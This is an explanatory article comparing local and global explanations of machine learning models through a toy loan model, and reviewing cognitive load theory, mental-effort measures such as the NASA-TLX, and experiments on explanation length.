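# Local and global explanations of machine learning models: how much mental effort they ask of non-expert users

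## What local and global explanations tell a user

A machine learning model is a program that developers fit to past data to produce outputs for new cases, such as a diagnosis, a price or a loan decision. Many models combine their inputs in ways that nobody can follow by reading the program. Researchers in explainable AI develop methods for explaining models in a form people can use, and they usually classify the explanations by scope. A local explanation describes why a model gave its output for one particular case, while a global explanation describes how the model behaves across all cases. *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) uses the reasons for rejecting one loan application as an example of the local kind, and the key features that govern how galaxies form as an example of the global kind.

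Studies with users are needed to find out whether local or global explanations take more mental effort for people without training in machine learning. The answer depends on both what an explanation contains and how many cases it covers. These two factors are easier to separate with a small model as an example.

### A toy loan model

Suppose a bank's model looks at six features (a feature is one input the model uses) and refuses an applicant who meets any of these rules:

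1. The applicant missed a payment and has debt above 40% of income.
2. The applicant earns under 20,000 and has no guarantor.
3. The applicant has been employed under six months and asks for over 10,000.

All other applicants get the loan. Ana has missed a payment, has debts equal to 45% of her income, earns 30,000, has been in her job for three years and is asking for 8,000. Rule 1 applies to her, so she is refused. At her income, whether she has a guarantor does not affect the decision.

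The rules contain six yes/no conditions, so there are 2⁶ = 64 possible combinations. A pair of conditions triggers its rule in only one of its four settings, which leaves 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 combinations that the model approves and 37 that it refuses. Rule 1 applies to 16 of them, because it fixes two conditions and leaves the other four free. (These are counts of possible combinations. Real applicants would crowd into some and leave others nearly empty.)

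### Three local explanations for Ana

The most direct explanation is the rule that fired: Ana missed a payment and her debt is above 40% of her income. In *Nothing Else Matters*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) call a rule like this an anchor, because changing the rest of the case almost never changes the output while the rule's conditions hold. They judge an anchor by its coverage, which is how many cases meet the conditions, and its precision, which is how often the model gives those cases the same output. Ana's rule covers 16 of the 64 combinations with perfect precision. Shortening it to "missed a payment" raises coverage to 32, but the model refuses only 23 of those, a precision of 72%. Adding a third condition, such as "earns 20,000 or more", lowers coverage to 8 without improving precision. Their algorithm therefore searches for the shortest rule whose precision is above a chosen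 threshold, 95% in most of their experiments. They use the rule's length as a stand-in for the reader's effort.

A counterfactual explanation describes a small change to the input that would have changed the output. The standard definition comes from Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell's *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (2017). Under this definition, the explanation gives the values of certain variables that led to the model's score, and other values that would have led to a different score with everything else constant. For example, Ana would have got the loan if her debt had been 40% of her income or less. She owes 13,500, so paying off 1,500 would bring her debt down to that level. She would also have got the loan with a clean payment record, but she can no longer change that. Wachter and colleagues expect most decisions to have several counterfactuals, and they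 warn that the smallest change is not always the most helpful, partly because people cannot change some variables.

This advice generalizes less well to other applicants than the rule does. Of the 16 combinations refused under rule 1, 7 are also refused under rule 2 or rule 3, so lowering the debt would change the decision to approval in only 9.

Feature attribution, the third format, gives each feature a number for how far it pushed this output up or down. The best-known recipe is the Shapley value, which game theorists devised to divide a joint payoff or cost among players. Applied to Ana, the procedure starts from a reference applicant. Put the features in a random order, switch them one at a time from the reference applicant's value to Ana's, and note how much the output moves at each switch. A feature's Shapley value is its average movement over all possible orders. In symbols, as in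 Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*:

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

N is the set of all d features, S is a set of features already switched to Ana's values, and v(S) is the output with those features switched. The term in brackets is the change in output when feature i is switched too. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the features in S come before i.

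Refusal counts as 1 and approval as 0. The reference applicant resembles Ana but has no missed payment and owes only 30% of income. Switching only the missed payment or only the debt to Ana's value leaves the output at 0, while switching both changes it to 1. In half of the orders in which the features can be switched, the missed payment comes after the debt and changes the output from 0 to 1. In the other half, it comes before the debt and changes nothing. Its value is the average, ½ × 1 + ½ × 0 = ½, and the debt gets ½ by the same reasoning. The remaining features get 0. The values add up to 1, the difference between Ana's output and the reference applicant's.

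The arithmetic is correct, but it leaves out the most important fact about Ana's refusal, which is that her missed payment and high debt count only together. A model that added half a point for each one separately would give her exactly the same attribution. This happens because the Shapley value divides whatever a combination of features produces evenly among those features, as *InstaSHAP* (2025) describes.

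The choice of reference matters just as much. When Ana is compared with somebody who also missed a payment but owes 30%, her debt gets 1 and her missed payment gets 0. Sarpong and Commey get the same pair of answers from the formula x₁x₂ and note that both are valid because each reflects a different comparison. The numbers also don't transfer between people. If an applicant triggers rules 1 and 2 at once and the reference has none of those four problems, each problem gets a quarter, so the missed payment counts half as much as in Ana's first comparison.

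In practice, people get attributions from software such as SHAP and LIME. SHAP estimates Shapley values, while LIME feeds the model altered copies of the case and fits a simple weighted sum to the outputs. Such methods often rank features differently for the same prediction. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison of six of them in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of one output was below 0.5. Different versions of the Shapley value can also disagree. Sundararajan and Najmi (2019) showed this in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* with a diabetes model that used only three of its ten features. One common version still gave non-zero attributions to the seven features the model ignored, and a reader could not tell from a bar chart that the model had ignored them.

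### Global explanations of the same model

For the toy model, the complete global explanation is the three rules. It meets the strict definition in *A Survey Of Methods For Explaining Black Box Models* (2018), which requires that a person can follow the model's whole logic to every possible outcome. Few models in use are this small, so most global explanations are summaries that leave out some of the model's logic.

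A feature-importance chart gives each feature one number for how much the model depends on it overall. One simple way to compute that number, among many, is to count how often changing one condition alone flips the decision. In the toy model, the count is 18 out of 64 combinations for every condition, so the chart would show six equal bars. Ana could learn from it that all six features matter, but not that they work in pairs, where the thresholds lie, or why the bank turned her down.

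A surrogate is a simpler model that imitates the original. "Refuse under rule 1 or rule 2" is a surrogate for the toy model. It has four conditions instead of six and gives the same answer as the toy model for 55 of the 64 combinations. With real models, the surrogate is often a decision tree, a branching series of yes/no questions. Bastani, Kim and Bastani (2017), in *Interpretability via Model Extraction*, fitted trees to larger models by querying them on many artificial cases, and used the trees to find faults. One of their models predicted whether breast cancer would return within 24 months. They had deliberately included the time until recurrence, which gives away the answer, among its inputs. That input appeared in all ten extracted trees and at the top of six.

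Feature-effect curves show how the output changes as one feature varies. The most common type, the partial dependence plot, averages over all the other features. If all 64 combinations were equally common, the curve for debt would stay at a 44% chance of refusal up to the 40% mark, then jump to 72% and stay there. But no individual applicant's chance of refusal rises by 28 percentage points, because crossing the mark turns approval into refusal for some applicants and changes nothing for the rest. An average curve can mislead in this way when features interact, so *Effector* (2024), a software package for drawing feature-effect curves, splits the cases into subregions and draws a curve for each.

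### Explanations for groups of cases

Splitting the toy model's applicants by payment record gives two debt curves instead of one. The chance of refusal rises from 44% to 100% at the mark for applicants who missed a payment, and stays at 44% at every level of debt for those who did not. Each curve is a group-level explanation, which describes how the model treats a set of similar cases. Other names for these include cohort, regional and subglobal explanations.

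In an example from *Incremental XAI* (Bo, Hao and Lim, 2024), an explanation of house prices adds $17,000 per bathroom for smaller houses, which are the majority, and $51,000 more per bathroom for larger ones. A single global figure would be wrong for both groups. *Regional Explanations* (2026) also argues for a scope between local and global, because LIME and a local Shapley method were found to misidentify the features that matter in some cases, even when the features are independent and the estimates are exact.

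Explanations that cover groups also show that the line between local and global is not sharp. Ana's rule explains one refusal, but it applies unchanged to 15 other combinations, and three such rules make up the entire model. Something similar can hold for much larger models. Ribeiro and colleagues explained two models of 400 trees each, and a pair of well-chosen anchors for each model covered most of the data, 65% for the one predicting income and 81% for the one predicting hospital readmission.

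### Fidelity

Fidelity is how closely an explanation matches what the model does. For a surrogate that outputs decisions, the usual measure is the share of cases on which the surrogate and the model agree. The two-rule surrogate agrees with the model on 55 of 64 cases, or 86%. That figure can be misleading, because the surrogate is wrong about every applicant whom rule 3 alone refuses. Those applicants account for all nine errors.

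Burger (2026), in *Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI*, found a related problem in local surrogates. He trained a small neural network on artificial data, picked 50 points where it gave two classes about equal probability, and fitted a simple model around each. The mean squared gap between the two models' probabilities was 0.054 over the whole neighbourhood but 0.109, about twice as large, close to the point being explained. An explanation can thus fit worst at the case it is meant to explain. Formal definitions allow this. *Explaining Neural Networks in Preference Learning* (2026) defines a local explanation as a simple model with low error within some distance of the case, and someone has to choose that distance.

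An explanation can have high fidelity to a model that makes mistakes. One of Bastani and colleagues' neural networks scored only 0.795 out of 1 at identifying the origin of wines, but the tree that imitated it scored 0.913 when they compared its answers with the network's. If rule 1 is a poor way to judge borrowers, a perfect explanation of Ana's refusal will reproduce that poor judgement.

### Kinds of non-expert user

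Non-expert users have no training in machine learning, but their positions differ widely. Ana is affected by the model's output and may see only one explanation in her life. A loan officer works with the model every day. A physician, or the bank's lawyer, is an expert in another field. In *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow*, Paterakis, Castellani and colleagues (2025) describe this last group as knowing the situation well but knowing little statistics, and expect its members to ask what a feasible intervention would do.

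How much a reader has to take in from an explanation depends partly on their background. Doshi-Velez and Kim note that a clinician can group autism and ADHD together as developmental diseases, and that experts may prefer a larger model that confirms what they know. Similarly, a loan officer may see "missed payment with high debt" as one familiar pattern, while Ana has to put two facts together. Readers also have different amounts of time. Someone at a bedside or a bank counter has minutes, while someone checking a model for discrimination perhaps has hours.

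Several papers match the type of explanation to the user's role. *Beyond Technocratic XAI* (2025) assigns local methods to the people who operate a system or are subject to it, and global methods to developers and validators. *On Behalf of the Stakeholders* (2024) likewise holds that customers and physicians need local explanations. A local explanation seems right for Ana. It is less obviously right for the loan officer, who sees hundreds of applicants and has to judge when to believe the model, which depends on how the model behaves in general.

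### Scope, labels and length

Studies define local and global explanations differently. *Impact of Explainable AI on Cognitive Load* (Herm, 2023) classes a display of similar cases as global, while *Design Patterns of Human-AI Interfaces in Healthcare* (2025) puts case-based explanations at the level of the single instance. Some formats can be both. *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword* (Xuan, Small and colleagues, 2024) counts a readable model as a global explanation that also gives local insight when a person traces one case through it. Readers therefore need to know what participants saw on the screen to interpret a result about "local explanations".

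An explanation's scope is also separate from its length. Doshi-Velez and Kim list scope among the features of the user's task, and the number of units of information among the features of the explanation. The toy model shows that the two are only loosely related.

| Explanation | Scope | What there is to read | Combinations it covers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rule that fired | Local | 2 conditions | 16 |
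| Counterfactual | Local | 1 change | 1, Ana's own |
| Feature attribution | Local | 6 numbers, 4 of them zero, and a reference applicant | 1, Ana's own |
| All three rules | Global | 6 conditions | 64 |
| Two-rule surrogate | Global | 4 conditions | 64, of which 9 wrongly |
| Feature-importance chart | Global | 6 bars | 64, on average only |
| Feature-effect curves | Global | 6 curves | 64, on average only |

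The two-rule surrogate has fewer items than Ana's attribution, so a global explanation can be shorter than a local one. An experiment that compares a two-line local rule with a page of global charts varies length and format as well as scope. Any of these could cause a difference in effort, as could the number of pieces the reader must hold in mind at once, which psychologists call element interactivity.

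The comparison also depends on how many cases a person has to understand. Bo and colleagues count the factors in explanations that are weighted sums. A global explanation has n factors and so does each local one, but understanding N cases through local explanations means taking in N × n factors. Ana has only one case, so she takes in n factors with either kind, while the loan officer, relying on local explanations alone, has to take in n factors again for every applicant.

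## What cognitive load theory predicts, and how mental effort is measured

Element interactivity comes from cognitive load theory, which the psychologist John Sweller began to develop in the 1980s to improve teaching. Cognitive load is the demand a task places on working memory, the small store in which people hold and combine information. According to the theory, people learn badly when a task needs more working memory than they have. Researchers who study explanations of models have borrowed the theory's vocabulary, predictions and scales for measuring mental effort.

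In *Story of a Research Program*, Sweller traces cognitive load theory to an experiment with number puzzles. Students could only multiply by 3 or subtract 29, and Sweller chose the numbers so that the only solution was to alternate the two moves. The undergraduates solved nearly all the puzzles without much trouble, but very few of them noticed the alternation. Somebody who reads explanations of single loan decisions could similarly follow each one and miss the rule behind them.

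### Working memory and schemas

Working memory holds only a few items, and only briefly. George Miller estimated about seven in 1956, and Nelson Cowan argued for about four in 2001. These limits apply to new information. Long-term memory has no comparable limit, and people can store knowledge there in organized structures that psychologists call schemas. When people retrieve a schema, it takes up little room in working memory, however much it contains.

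Sweller, van Merrienboer and Paas (2019) note in *Cognitive Architecture and Instructional Design* that a fluent reader takes in a word such as "characteristics" as a single item, while someone learning to read English has to piece together a row of squiggles. They also cite Adriaan de Groot's research on chess, which traced players' skill to the board positions they remembered and the best move for each.

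The complexity of a text depends partly on who is reading it. In *A Cognitive Load Theory Approach to Defining and Measuring Task Complexity*, Chen, Paas and Sweller (2023) measure complexity by counting interacting elements. An element is anything the reader has to process, and elements interact if the reader can't understand one without the others. Chemical symbols don't interact, since a student can learn that Na means sodium without thinking about chlorine. Learning all of them is difficult because there are so many, but it puts little into working memory at once. Solving a/b = c for a is a much smaller task, but its elements interact far more. Chen and colleagues count 1 element for someone who already knows the method and 28 for a novice, including every symbol, the decision to multiply both sides by b, and the cancelling that leaves a alone.

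Chen and colleagues call these counts estimates, because nobody can measure exactly what a reader already knows. They expect small differences in the count not to show up in experiments, and note that most experimenters compare materials that differ greatly. *Cognitive load theory, educational research, and instructional design* (de Jong, 2009) notes that the count also misses some sources of difficulty. For example, children find some versions of the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving disks between pegs, much harder than others that take the same number of moves.

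### Intrinsic, extraneous and germane load

Intrinsic load comes from the complexity of the material relative to what the reader already knows. Extraneous load comes from how the material is presented. The rule behind Ana's refusal has some intrinsic load for her, and if the bank buries it in a page of legal wording, that adds extraneous load. Better design can remove the extraneous load, but the intrinsic load changes only if the bank explains something simpler or Ana learns more.

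The 1998 version of the theory had a third type, germane load, for the working memory that people devote to building schemas. Germane load could use the working memory that a better presentation had freed. If it replaced extraneous load in this way, improving the presentation should have left the total load unchanged, but numerous studies found that the total fell. Sweller and colleagues therefore no longer count germane load as a separate load. They now define it as the share of working memory that a learner spends on the intrinsic load, and the total is the sum of only intrinsic and extraneous load.

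### Four effects that bear on explanations

Novices usually learn more from studying solved problems than from solving them. Sweller and Graham Cooper reported this worked example effect in 1985, using algebra. People who solve a problem alone have to keep the current state, the goal and the possible moves in mind, and they don't know which steps will lead to a dead end. With a solved problem, they can look at one step and ignore the rest. A local explanation resembles a worked example, because it shows how the model got from one applicant's details to one output. But the resemblance has a drawback, because learners often skim worked examples. Teachers therefore leave gaps for them to fill in or ask them to explain the steps to themselves.

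The split-attention effect occurs when a reader needs two sources that can't be understood separately, such as a geometry diagram and a list of steps. Chen and colleagues count about eight elements for one such problem, most of them for searching the diagram for the right angles, but only two when the steps are written on the diagram. Suppose the bank's letter gives the 40% limit on one page and Ana's debt and income on another. She would have to find her debt and income and work out a percentage while remembering the limit. She would not have to do this if the letter said, "Your debt is 45% of your income, and our limit is 40%."

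Redundancy arises when two sources each make sense alone. In 1991, Paul Chandler and Sweller tested a diagram of blood flowing through the heart and lungs, with and without text that described the same flow. People learned more from the diagram alone, apparently because those who also had the text spent effort finding out that it added nothing. By this reasoning, a bar chart of feature attributions with a sentence repeating each number could be worse than the chart or the sentences alone. But the evidence is mixed. De Jong cites a 2008 experiment by Richard Mayer and Cheryl Johnson in which repeated information helped learners when it was short and close to what it repeated. He adds that people may come to understand a graph and a formula by working out how the two correspond.

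Help that benefits novices does less for people who know more and can eventually hold them back, which is called the expertise reversal effect. Experienced learners have to process guidance they no longer need, and they do better with unsolved problems than with worked examples.

### Predictions for the loan model

Chen and colleagues count four elements in the formula for the area of a parallelogram: the area, the base, the height and the multiplication. Rule 1 of the toy model also has four, counted the same way: the missed payment, the debt above 40%, the "and" that joins them, and the refusal. The three rules have 12 elements in total, but they are alternatives, so Ana can check them one at a time and never hold more than four elements in mind.

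| Explanation | Elements in total, for Ana | Most she must hold at once | Elements in total, for a loan officer who recognizes each pattern |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rule that refused Ana | 4 | 4 | 1 |
| Two-rule surrogate | 8 | 4 | 2 |
| All three rules | 12 | 4 | 3 |

For a single reading, the theory predicts that the local explanation takes less effort. Ana has less to read, and she doesn't have to search for the rule that applies to her. But a short global explanation may take almost as little effort, since the most she has to hold in mind at once is the same. Given what Chen and colleagues expect of small differences in the count, an experiment with a model this small could easily find no difference in effort. The gap should be large only when the parts of the global description depend on each other, as in a deep decision tree, where a reader can't make sense of a lower branch without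 remembering the branches above it.

The number of elements a reader must keep in mind at once also depends on the reader's question. Rules 1 and 2 didn't interact for Ana, but they do for an applicant who meets both and wants the cheapest way to get the loan. He has to find changes that would make neither rule apply to him, so he must consider all eight of their elements together, along with the cost of each possible change.

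A loan officer who recognizes each rule as a familiar pattern has only three elements to process in the full description. The officer could benefit from a page that would overload Ana, and might find it tiresome to read the rule again for every refusal. But expertise is specific to a subject. Years of lending don't give an officer a schema for Shapley values, and a data scientist who reads an attribution chart at a glance may have little sense of how to judge borrowers.

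Cognitive load theory also has implications for when to present information. Sweller and colleagues describe a companion model for designing whole courses. Under this model, learners should study how a field is organized before they start a task, because that information has high element interactivity, and should get step-by-step instructions at the moment of use. At the bank, the officer would learn the three rules before opening any files, then see the relevant rule during each decision. A 2002 experiment by Edwina Pollock and colleagues also supports starting with the parts. People who saw the elements of some complex material separately, and then the whole, learned more than people who saw the whole twice. Neither the course-design model nor the experiment involved explanations of machine learning models, so applying them to the bank is an extrapolation.

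### Matching the explanation to the question

Element counts describe the material and the reader but largely leave out what the reader wants to do with the material, which cognitive fit theory addresses. Iris Vessey, an information systems researcher, proposed the theory in 1991 to explain why experiments on graphs and tables had produced conflicting results. She argued that a format works when it supplies the kind of information the task requires. For example, a table is good for finding an exact figure, and a graph is good for spotting a trend. With the wrong format, people have to translate the information before they can start the task. Herm applies the theory to explanations of models and expects an unsuitable type of explanation to lead to poor performance.

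On this view, neither local nor global explanations are easier in general. A counterfactual suits Ana if she wants to know what to change, but a loan officer who wants to know which kinds of applicant the model rejects would have to reconstruct the rules from many counterfactuals. The full set of rules answers the officer's question directly but gives Ana more than she asked for. The feature-importance chart, with its six equal bars, has hardly any interacting elements but answers neither question, which shows that an explanation can impose a low load simply because it contains little useful information.

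In *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2019), the computer scientist Tim Miller reviewed work in philosophy, psychology and cognitive science on how people explain things to each other. Two of the paper's findings bear directly on scope. People's why-questions are contrastive, meaning that people ask why one thing happened rather than another, even if they leave the alternative unsaid. People also expect an answer that selects one or two causes from the many that contributed.

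Suppose Ana wants to know why the bank refused her and not her neighbour, who also missed a payment but has little debt. Her debt alone explains the difference, although the rule for refusing her has two conditions. Shapley values also change with the reference applicant, so a reader who doesn't know who that applicant is can't tell which comparison the values are based on.

Miller's argument supports local explanations for somebody like Ana. It is based on what people look for in an explanation and has little to do with working memory capacity. An explanation that satisfies people can still leave them with a wrong idea of the model. If Ana concludes from the comparison with her neighbour that only debt matters, she may not realize that her payment record counts too.

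### Asking people how much effort they spent

Most researchers measure mental effort by asking people to report it. In 1992, Fred Paas introduced a single question in which people rate their effort on a nine-point scale, from "very, very low" to "very, very high". Sweller and colleagues argue that this rating is simple, sensitive to small differences and no less valid than physiological measures.

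De Jong is much less satisfied with it. Researchers have used scales with 5, 7, 9, 10 and 100 points, and some ask how difficult the material was instead of how much effort people put in. The two questions can produce opposite results. For example, a person who gives up on a page that is too hard might report high difficulty and little effort. Scores can't be compared between studies either. In one experiment, the group that learned best rated its load at around 3 out of 7, while in another the group that learned worst gave 2.5. In Paas's own 1992 study, the groups reported the same effort during practice, even though they later performed differently.

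Timing also affects the rating. Sweller and colleagues report that a single rating at the end is higher than the average of ratings given after each task. It is unclear whether people take duration into account, so a 5 after five minutes may not mean the same as a 5 after ten. This uncertainty is a serious problem when comparing local and global explanations. A loan officer could rate each of a hundred local explanations as easy and still have worked harder that day than a colleague who spent twenty demanding minutes on the full set of rules.

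The other common instrument is the NASA Task Load Index, or NASA-TLX, which Sandra Hart and Lowell Staveland developed at NASA in the 1980s. People rate six things from 0 to 100: mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, performance, effort and frustration. In the original procedure, they also go through all 15 pairs of these scales and choose the one in each pair that contributed more to their workload. The number of times they choose a scale is its weight w, and the final score is the weighted average of the ratings r:

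$$\text{TLX} = \frac{1}{15}\sum_{k=1}^{6} w_k\, r_k$$

Suppose Ana rates the bank's letter 80 for mental demand, 70 for effort, 60 for frustration, 40 for performance, 20 for time pressure and 0 for physical demand. If her weights in that order are 5, 4, 3, 2, 1 and 0, her score is 960/15 = 64. The plain average of the six ratings is only 45, mainly because it gives physical demand as much weight as the other ratings, though it hardly matters in reading a letter.

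Many researchers nevertheless skip the weights and use the plain average, known as the raw TLX. Pahr and Di Bartolomeo (2025) compared the versions in *Investigating the Task Load of Investigating the Task Load in Visualization Studies*, a small experiment with 20 complete responses. The seven people who did the full procedure had a raw score of 51.81 for a chart-reading task and a weighted score of 65.29. They took a median of 156 seconds to complete the questionnaire, compared with 81 seconds for people who did the short version, and found it more frustrating. In Hart's review of 29 earlier comparisons, the raw score was more sensitive than the weighted score in some, less sensitive in others and equally sensitive in the rest.

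The questionnaire is very common in research on how people use computers. *Synthetic TLX* (Kuo, Morris and colleagues, 2026) cites a count of 522 papers that used it at CHI, the field's main conference, between 2006 and 2024. Its use varies in ways that matter when comparing results. *Explanation format does not matter; but explanations do* (2025) used it to test explanations of Bayesian optimization, a technique for choosing which settings to try next. With explanations in the form of rules, participants' average mental demand fell from 64.1 to 59.4, a small change next to a standard deviation of about 25. Their performance rating rose from 33.8 to 53.1, which the study treats as an improvement, although a higher mark on that scale means poorer performance on NASA's own form.

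Some questionnaires try to separate the types of load. In *Human-centered explanation does not fit all* (2025), participants report how hard the information is to understand (intrinsic load), how hard it is to tell important information from unimportant (extraneous load), and how far each explanation improved their understanding of the decision (germane load). The last answer is better read as a report of perceived understanding than as a measure of effort, especially now that the theory no longer treats germane load as a separate load.

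### Time, second tasks and signals from the body

Response time is easy to record but hard to interpret. A reader may be slow because the explanation is confusing or because it is interesting. Herm notes that longer times can reflect a commitment to understanding the explanation, while shorter times can be a sign of over-reliance, which means following the model's advice when it is wrong. Error rates are also ambiguous, since people may work harder on a difficult task and make no more mistakes than on an easier one.

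In the secondary-task method, participants do something simple alongside the main task, such as pressing a key when the screen changes colour or tapping a rhythm with one foot. If they respond more slowly or lose the rhythm, the main task is presumably taking up more of their working memory. The method measures load as it occurs, so participants don't have to recall it afterwards. However, the extra task adds load, and the results don't separate intrinsic from extraneous load.

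Researchers can also take physiological measurements during the task. Pupils widen as load increases, although Pascal van Gerven and colleagues found this in young adults but not in old ones. Electroencephalography, which records the brain's electrical activity through the scalp, has detected expected differences between versions of a learning task. Findings differ on whether heart rate tracks mental work or mainly time pressure and emotional strain. Kuo and colleagues find no consensus on which signal is most reliable, and many researchers lack access to the equipment.

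A newer approach estimates mental effort without participants. Kuo and colleagues had AI agents forecast NASA-TLX scores for three computer tasks and compared the forecasts with ratings from 162 people. The forecasts were closest when the agent had a description of a person to imitate and carried out the task itself. But agents and people differed in which sources of load raised their scores. A designer could perhaps use such forecasts to discard a poor layout early, though they are a weak basis for deciding whether scope or presentation makes an explanation hard.

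De Jong considers it a basic limitation that all these methods compare one condition with another, while the theory is about overload, which depends on whether the load exceeds a person's capacity. If a local explanation gets a lower effort rating than a global one, both may still be well within people's capacity, or both beyond it.

### Combining effort with performance

Low effort is worth little if readers come away with nothing. Paas and Jeroen van Merriënboer therefore combined effort and performance into one efficiency score in 1993. In its usual form, it is

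$$E = \frac{z_P - z_R}{\sqrt{2}}$$

Here z_P is standardized performance and z_R is standardized rated effort. Standardizing a value means subtracting the average over all participants and dividing by the standard deviation, so that 0 is average and 1 is one standard deviation above it. On a graph of z_P against z_R, E is a point's distance from the line where the two are equal, which is their difference divided by √2.

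In a hypothetical experiment, half the participants read page A about the loan model, half read page B, and all then answer questions. The overall average is 70% correct with a standard deviation of 20, and average reported effort is 5 with a standard deviation of 2. Readers of page A average 80% correct and an effort of 4, so z_P = 0.5, z_R = −0.5 and E = 1/√2 ≈ 0.71. Readers of page B average 60% and an effort of 6, so E ≈ −0.71.

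If page A were instead hard but taught well (80%, effort 6) and page B were easy but taught little (60%, effort 4), both would get an efficiency of exactly 0. De Jong objects to the formula because it can give such different results the same score, and a bank might have good reason to prefer one page to the other. Researchers who report efficiency should therefore also report the performance and effort scores behind it. De Jong also found mistakes in published versions of the formula, including one with the terms swapped, which would count high effort and poor performance as efficient.

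The result also depends on when participants rate their effort. Paas and van Merriënboer used effort during the test, which reflects how easily people can apply what they have learned. Most later studies used effort during learning. This choice could reverse a ranking of explanations, because a set of rules might be hard to read but make every later question easy to answer.

A version with time subtracts standardized time z_T too:

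$$E_3 = \frac{z_P - z_R - z_T}{\sqrt{3}}$$

Suppose that, in the first set of results, people read for 60 seconds on average, with a standard deviation of 20, and that page A takes 70 seconds. Then z_T = 0.5 for page A, and its efficiency is 0.5/√3 ≈ 0.29. Page A still comes out ahead, but by less. The extra ten seconds should count against it only if the reader is in a hurry.

Herm's version multiplies performance by speed, subtracts effort and divides the result by √2. This makes sense if the performance and speed scales start at zero. With ordinary standardized scores it would mislead, because someone who scores below average on both (−1 × −1) would get the same product, +1, as someone who scores above average on both (1 × 1).

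### Does a theory of learning apply to someone who reads once?

Cognitive load theory is about learning. In its experiments, researchers typically give people something to study and test them on it afterwards, and they consider extra effort worthwhile if it helps with later problems. Ana wants to know why the bank refused her and what she can do about it. She has no later problems to solve. Sweller and colleagues distinguish their theory from models of mental workload, which deal with performance at work. Kuo and colleagues point out that cognitive load theory came from education and mental workload from engineering, although papers on workload often cite cognitive load theory as their foundation.

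Ana's working memory is still limited, and scattered or repeated information still adds to her load. *Precision Proactivity* (2025), a study of load in AI-assisted work, uses only this part of the theory and divides load into intrinsic and extraneous. The effects that depend on building schemas apply less well to her. For instance, varied examples raise the load during practice but help people with new problems later, so a one-time reader would have the extra load without the benefit. The loan officer, who uses the model every day, is much closer to the kind of learner the theory usually describes.

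The experimental conditions are another reason for caution. De Jong describes studies in which people had two and a half minutes for a slideshow or three minutes for a series of pictures, often on topics that didn't interest them. Many of the studies didn't let them take notes or go back. He doubts that such results apply to real courses, where learners can do both. Ana may also spend only two or three minutes on a letter from the bank, but she cares about what it says, and she can reread it and make notes. Some effects shrink or disappear when people control the pace. In several studies with self-paced material, for example, learners no longer gained from hearing a text instead of reading it. Overload is therefore more likely when people have to decide quickly than when they can take their time.

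### Can the theory be wrong?

De Jong's most serious criticism is that the theory is hard or even impossible to falsify. In the version with three types of load, when a group works harder, a researcher can call the extra load germane if the group learned more and extraneous if it learned less. The 1998 article attributed the benefit of varied practice to germane load. In the same year, Marcel de Croock and colleagues found that varied practice helped people with new problems without any increase in reported load, which fits poorly with that explanation.

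Measuring each type of load separately would settle the matter, and researchers have tried. Jimmie Leppink and colleagues built a ten-question scale to do this. Sweller and colleagues consider the results promising for intrinsic and extraneous load but ask for more evidence. De Jong, writing before that scale appeared, found earlier attempts inconsistent and doubted that students can tell the types apart. It would be hard for Ana to judge how much of her trouble came from the rule and how much from the letter. Comparing two letters that state the same rule would be a better test of how much the letter contributed.

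Dropping germane load as a separate quantity removes the easiest way to explain away contrary results, since extra load can no longer be called good simply because people learned more. Sweller (2023), in *The Development of Cognitive Load Theory*, answers the broader charge that the theory can fit any result. He argues that failed replications can come from a theory that lacks detail, and that adding the detail often reveals why a result didn't hold. Expertise reversal fits this account because it identifies the point at which worked examples stop helping. The online-learning researcher Stephen Downes wonders whether anyone can ever prove a theory that adapts to whatever contradicts it. *How Scientific Is Cognitive Load Theory Research* offers a partial defence. Of 16 articles from 2020 and 2023 that tested the theory directly, 14 used experiments or interventions, whereas most other articles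 in the same journals were observational. But even good experiments can't support a theory that fits every result, so a prediction that could have failed is a stronger defence.

In 1994, Sweller and Chandler counted the interacting elements in lessons on using computer programs. Split attention and redundancy harmed learning considerably in lessons with many interacting elements, but not at all in lessons with few. An experimenter can likewise count the interacting elements in explanations for a given kind of reader, and predict in advance which pairs of explanations should differ in effort and which should not.

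## Experiments on the length and format of explanations

Experiments have partly tested whether the number of elements in an explanation is a good guide to the effort it requires. Several research groups have varied the length, format or familiarity of explanations and measured people's speed, accuracy and reported effort. They didn't compare local explanations with global ones, so their results show how much effort can come from other properties.

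### Longer rule lists and new concepts

The most detailed evidence on length comes from *How do Humans Understand Explanations from Machine Learning Systems?* (Narayanan, Chen and colleagues, 2018). Participants read some facts about an alien, a list of rules describing its tastes and a suggested meal, then judged whether the meal fitted the rules. In one list, the alien is sad when it rains at the weekend, and a sad alien wants vegetables with candy, or else spices. The aliens were fictional, so participants could not rely on prior knowledge, and each question introduced a new alien with new rules. A second set of questions had the same structure but used symptoms and medicines. The researchers wrote all the rules by hand to control their length and wording.

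A year later, *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation* (Lage, Chen and colleagues, 2019) added two tasks. In forward simulation, participants predicted the model's output, in this case by choosing a meal themselves. In the other task, they answered a counterfactual question about whether the alien's satisfaction with the suggested meal would change if one of the facts changed. Lage and colleagues recruited 900 people online and analysed the answers of 367. Most of those excluded had failed the practice questions. Participants were asked to put accuracy first and speed second.

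The table gives their estimates of how many seconds each change added to a correct answer.

| Change to the rule list | Extra seconds, meals | Extra seconds, medicines |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One more line | 1.0 | 1.2 |
| One more item in each line's list of meals or medicines | 1.6 | 2.4 |
| One more concept to work out | 5.9 | 6.0 |
| Naming the concepts on separate lines instead of spelling them out | 7.9 | 13.0 |
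| One more repetition of the conditions | 0.9 | 1.9 |

At these rates, going from two lines to ten adds 8 or 9 seconds, while going from one concept to five adds about 24 seconds. The effect of concepts was statistically significant for both meals and medicines. After a correction for the number of tests, the effect of lines was significant for only one of them, and the effect of repetition was significant for neither.

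A concept here means a combination of conditions that the reader has to treat as one thing, such as being sad. Lage and colleagues call it a cognitive chunk. The term comes from research on memory. For example, people find the letters CIAFBINSA easier to remember as CIA, FBI and NSA. Counting chunks measures an explanation by how many concepts it contains, which can differ a lot from how many lines it has.

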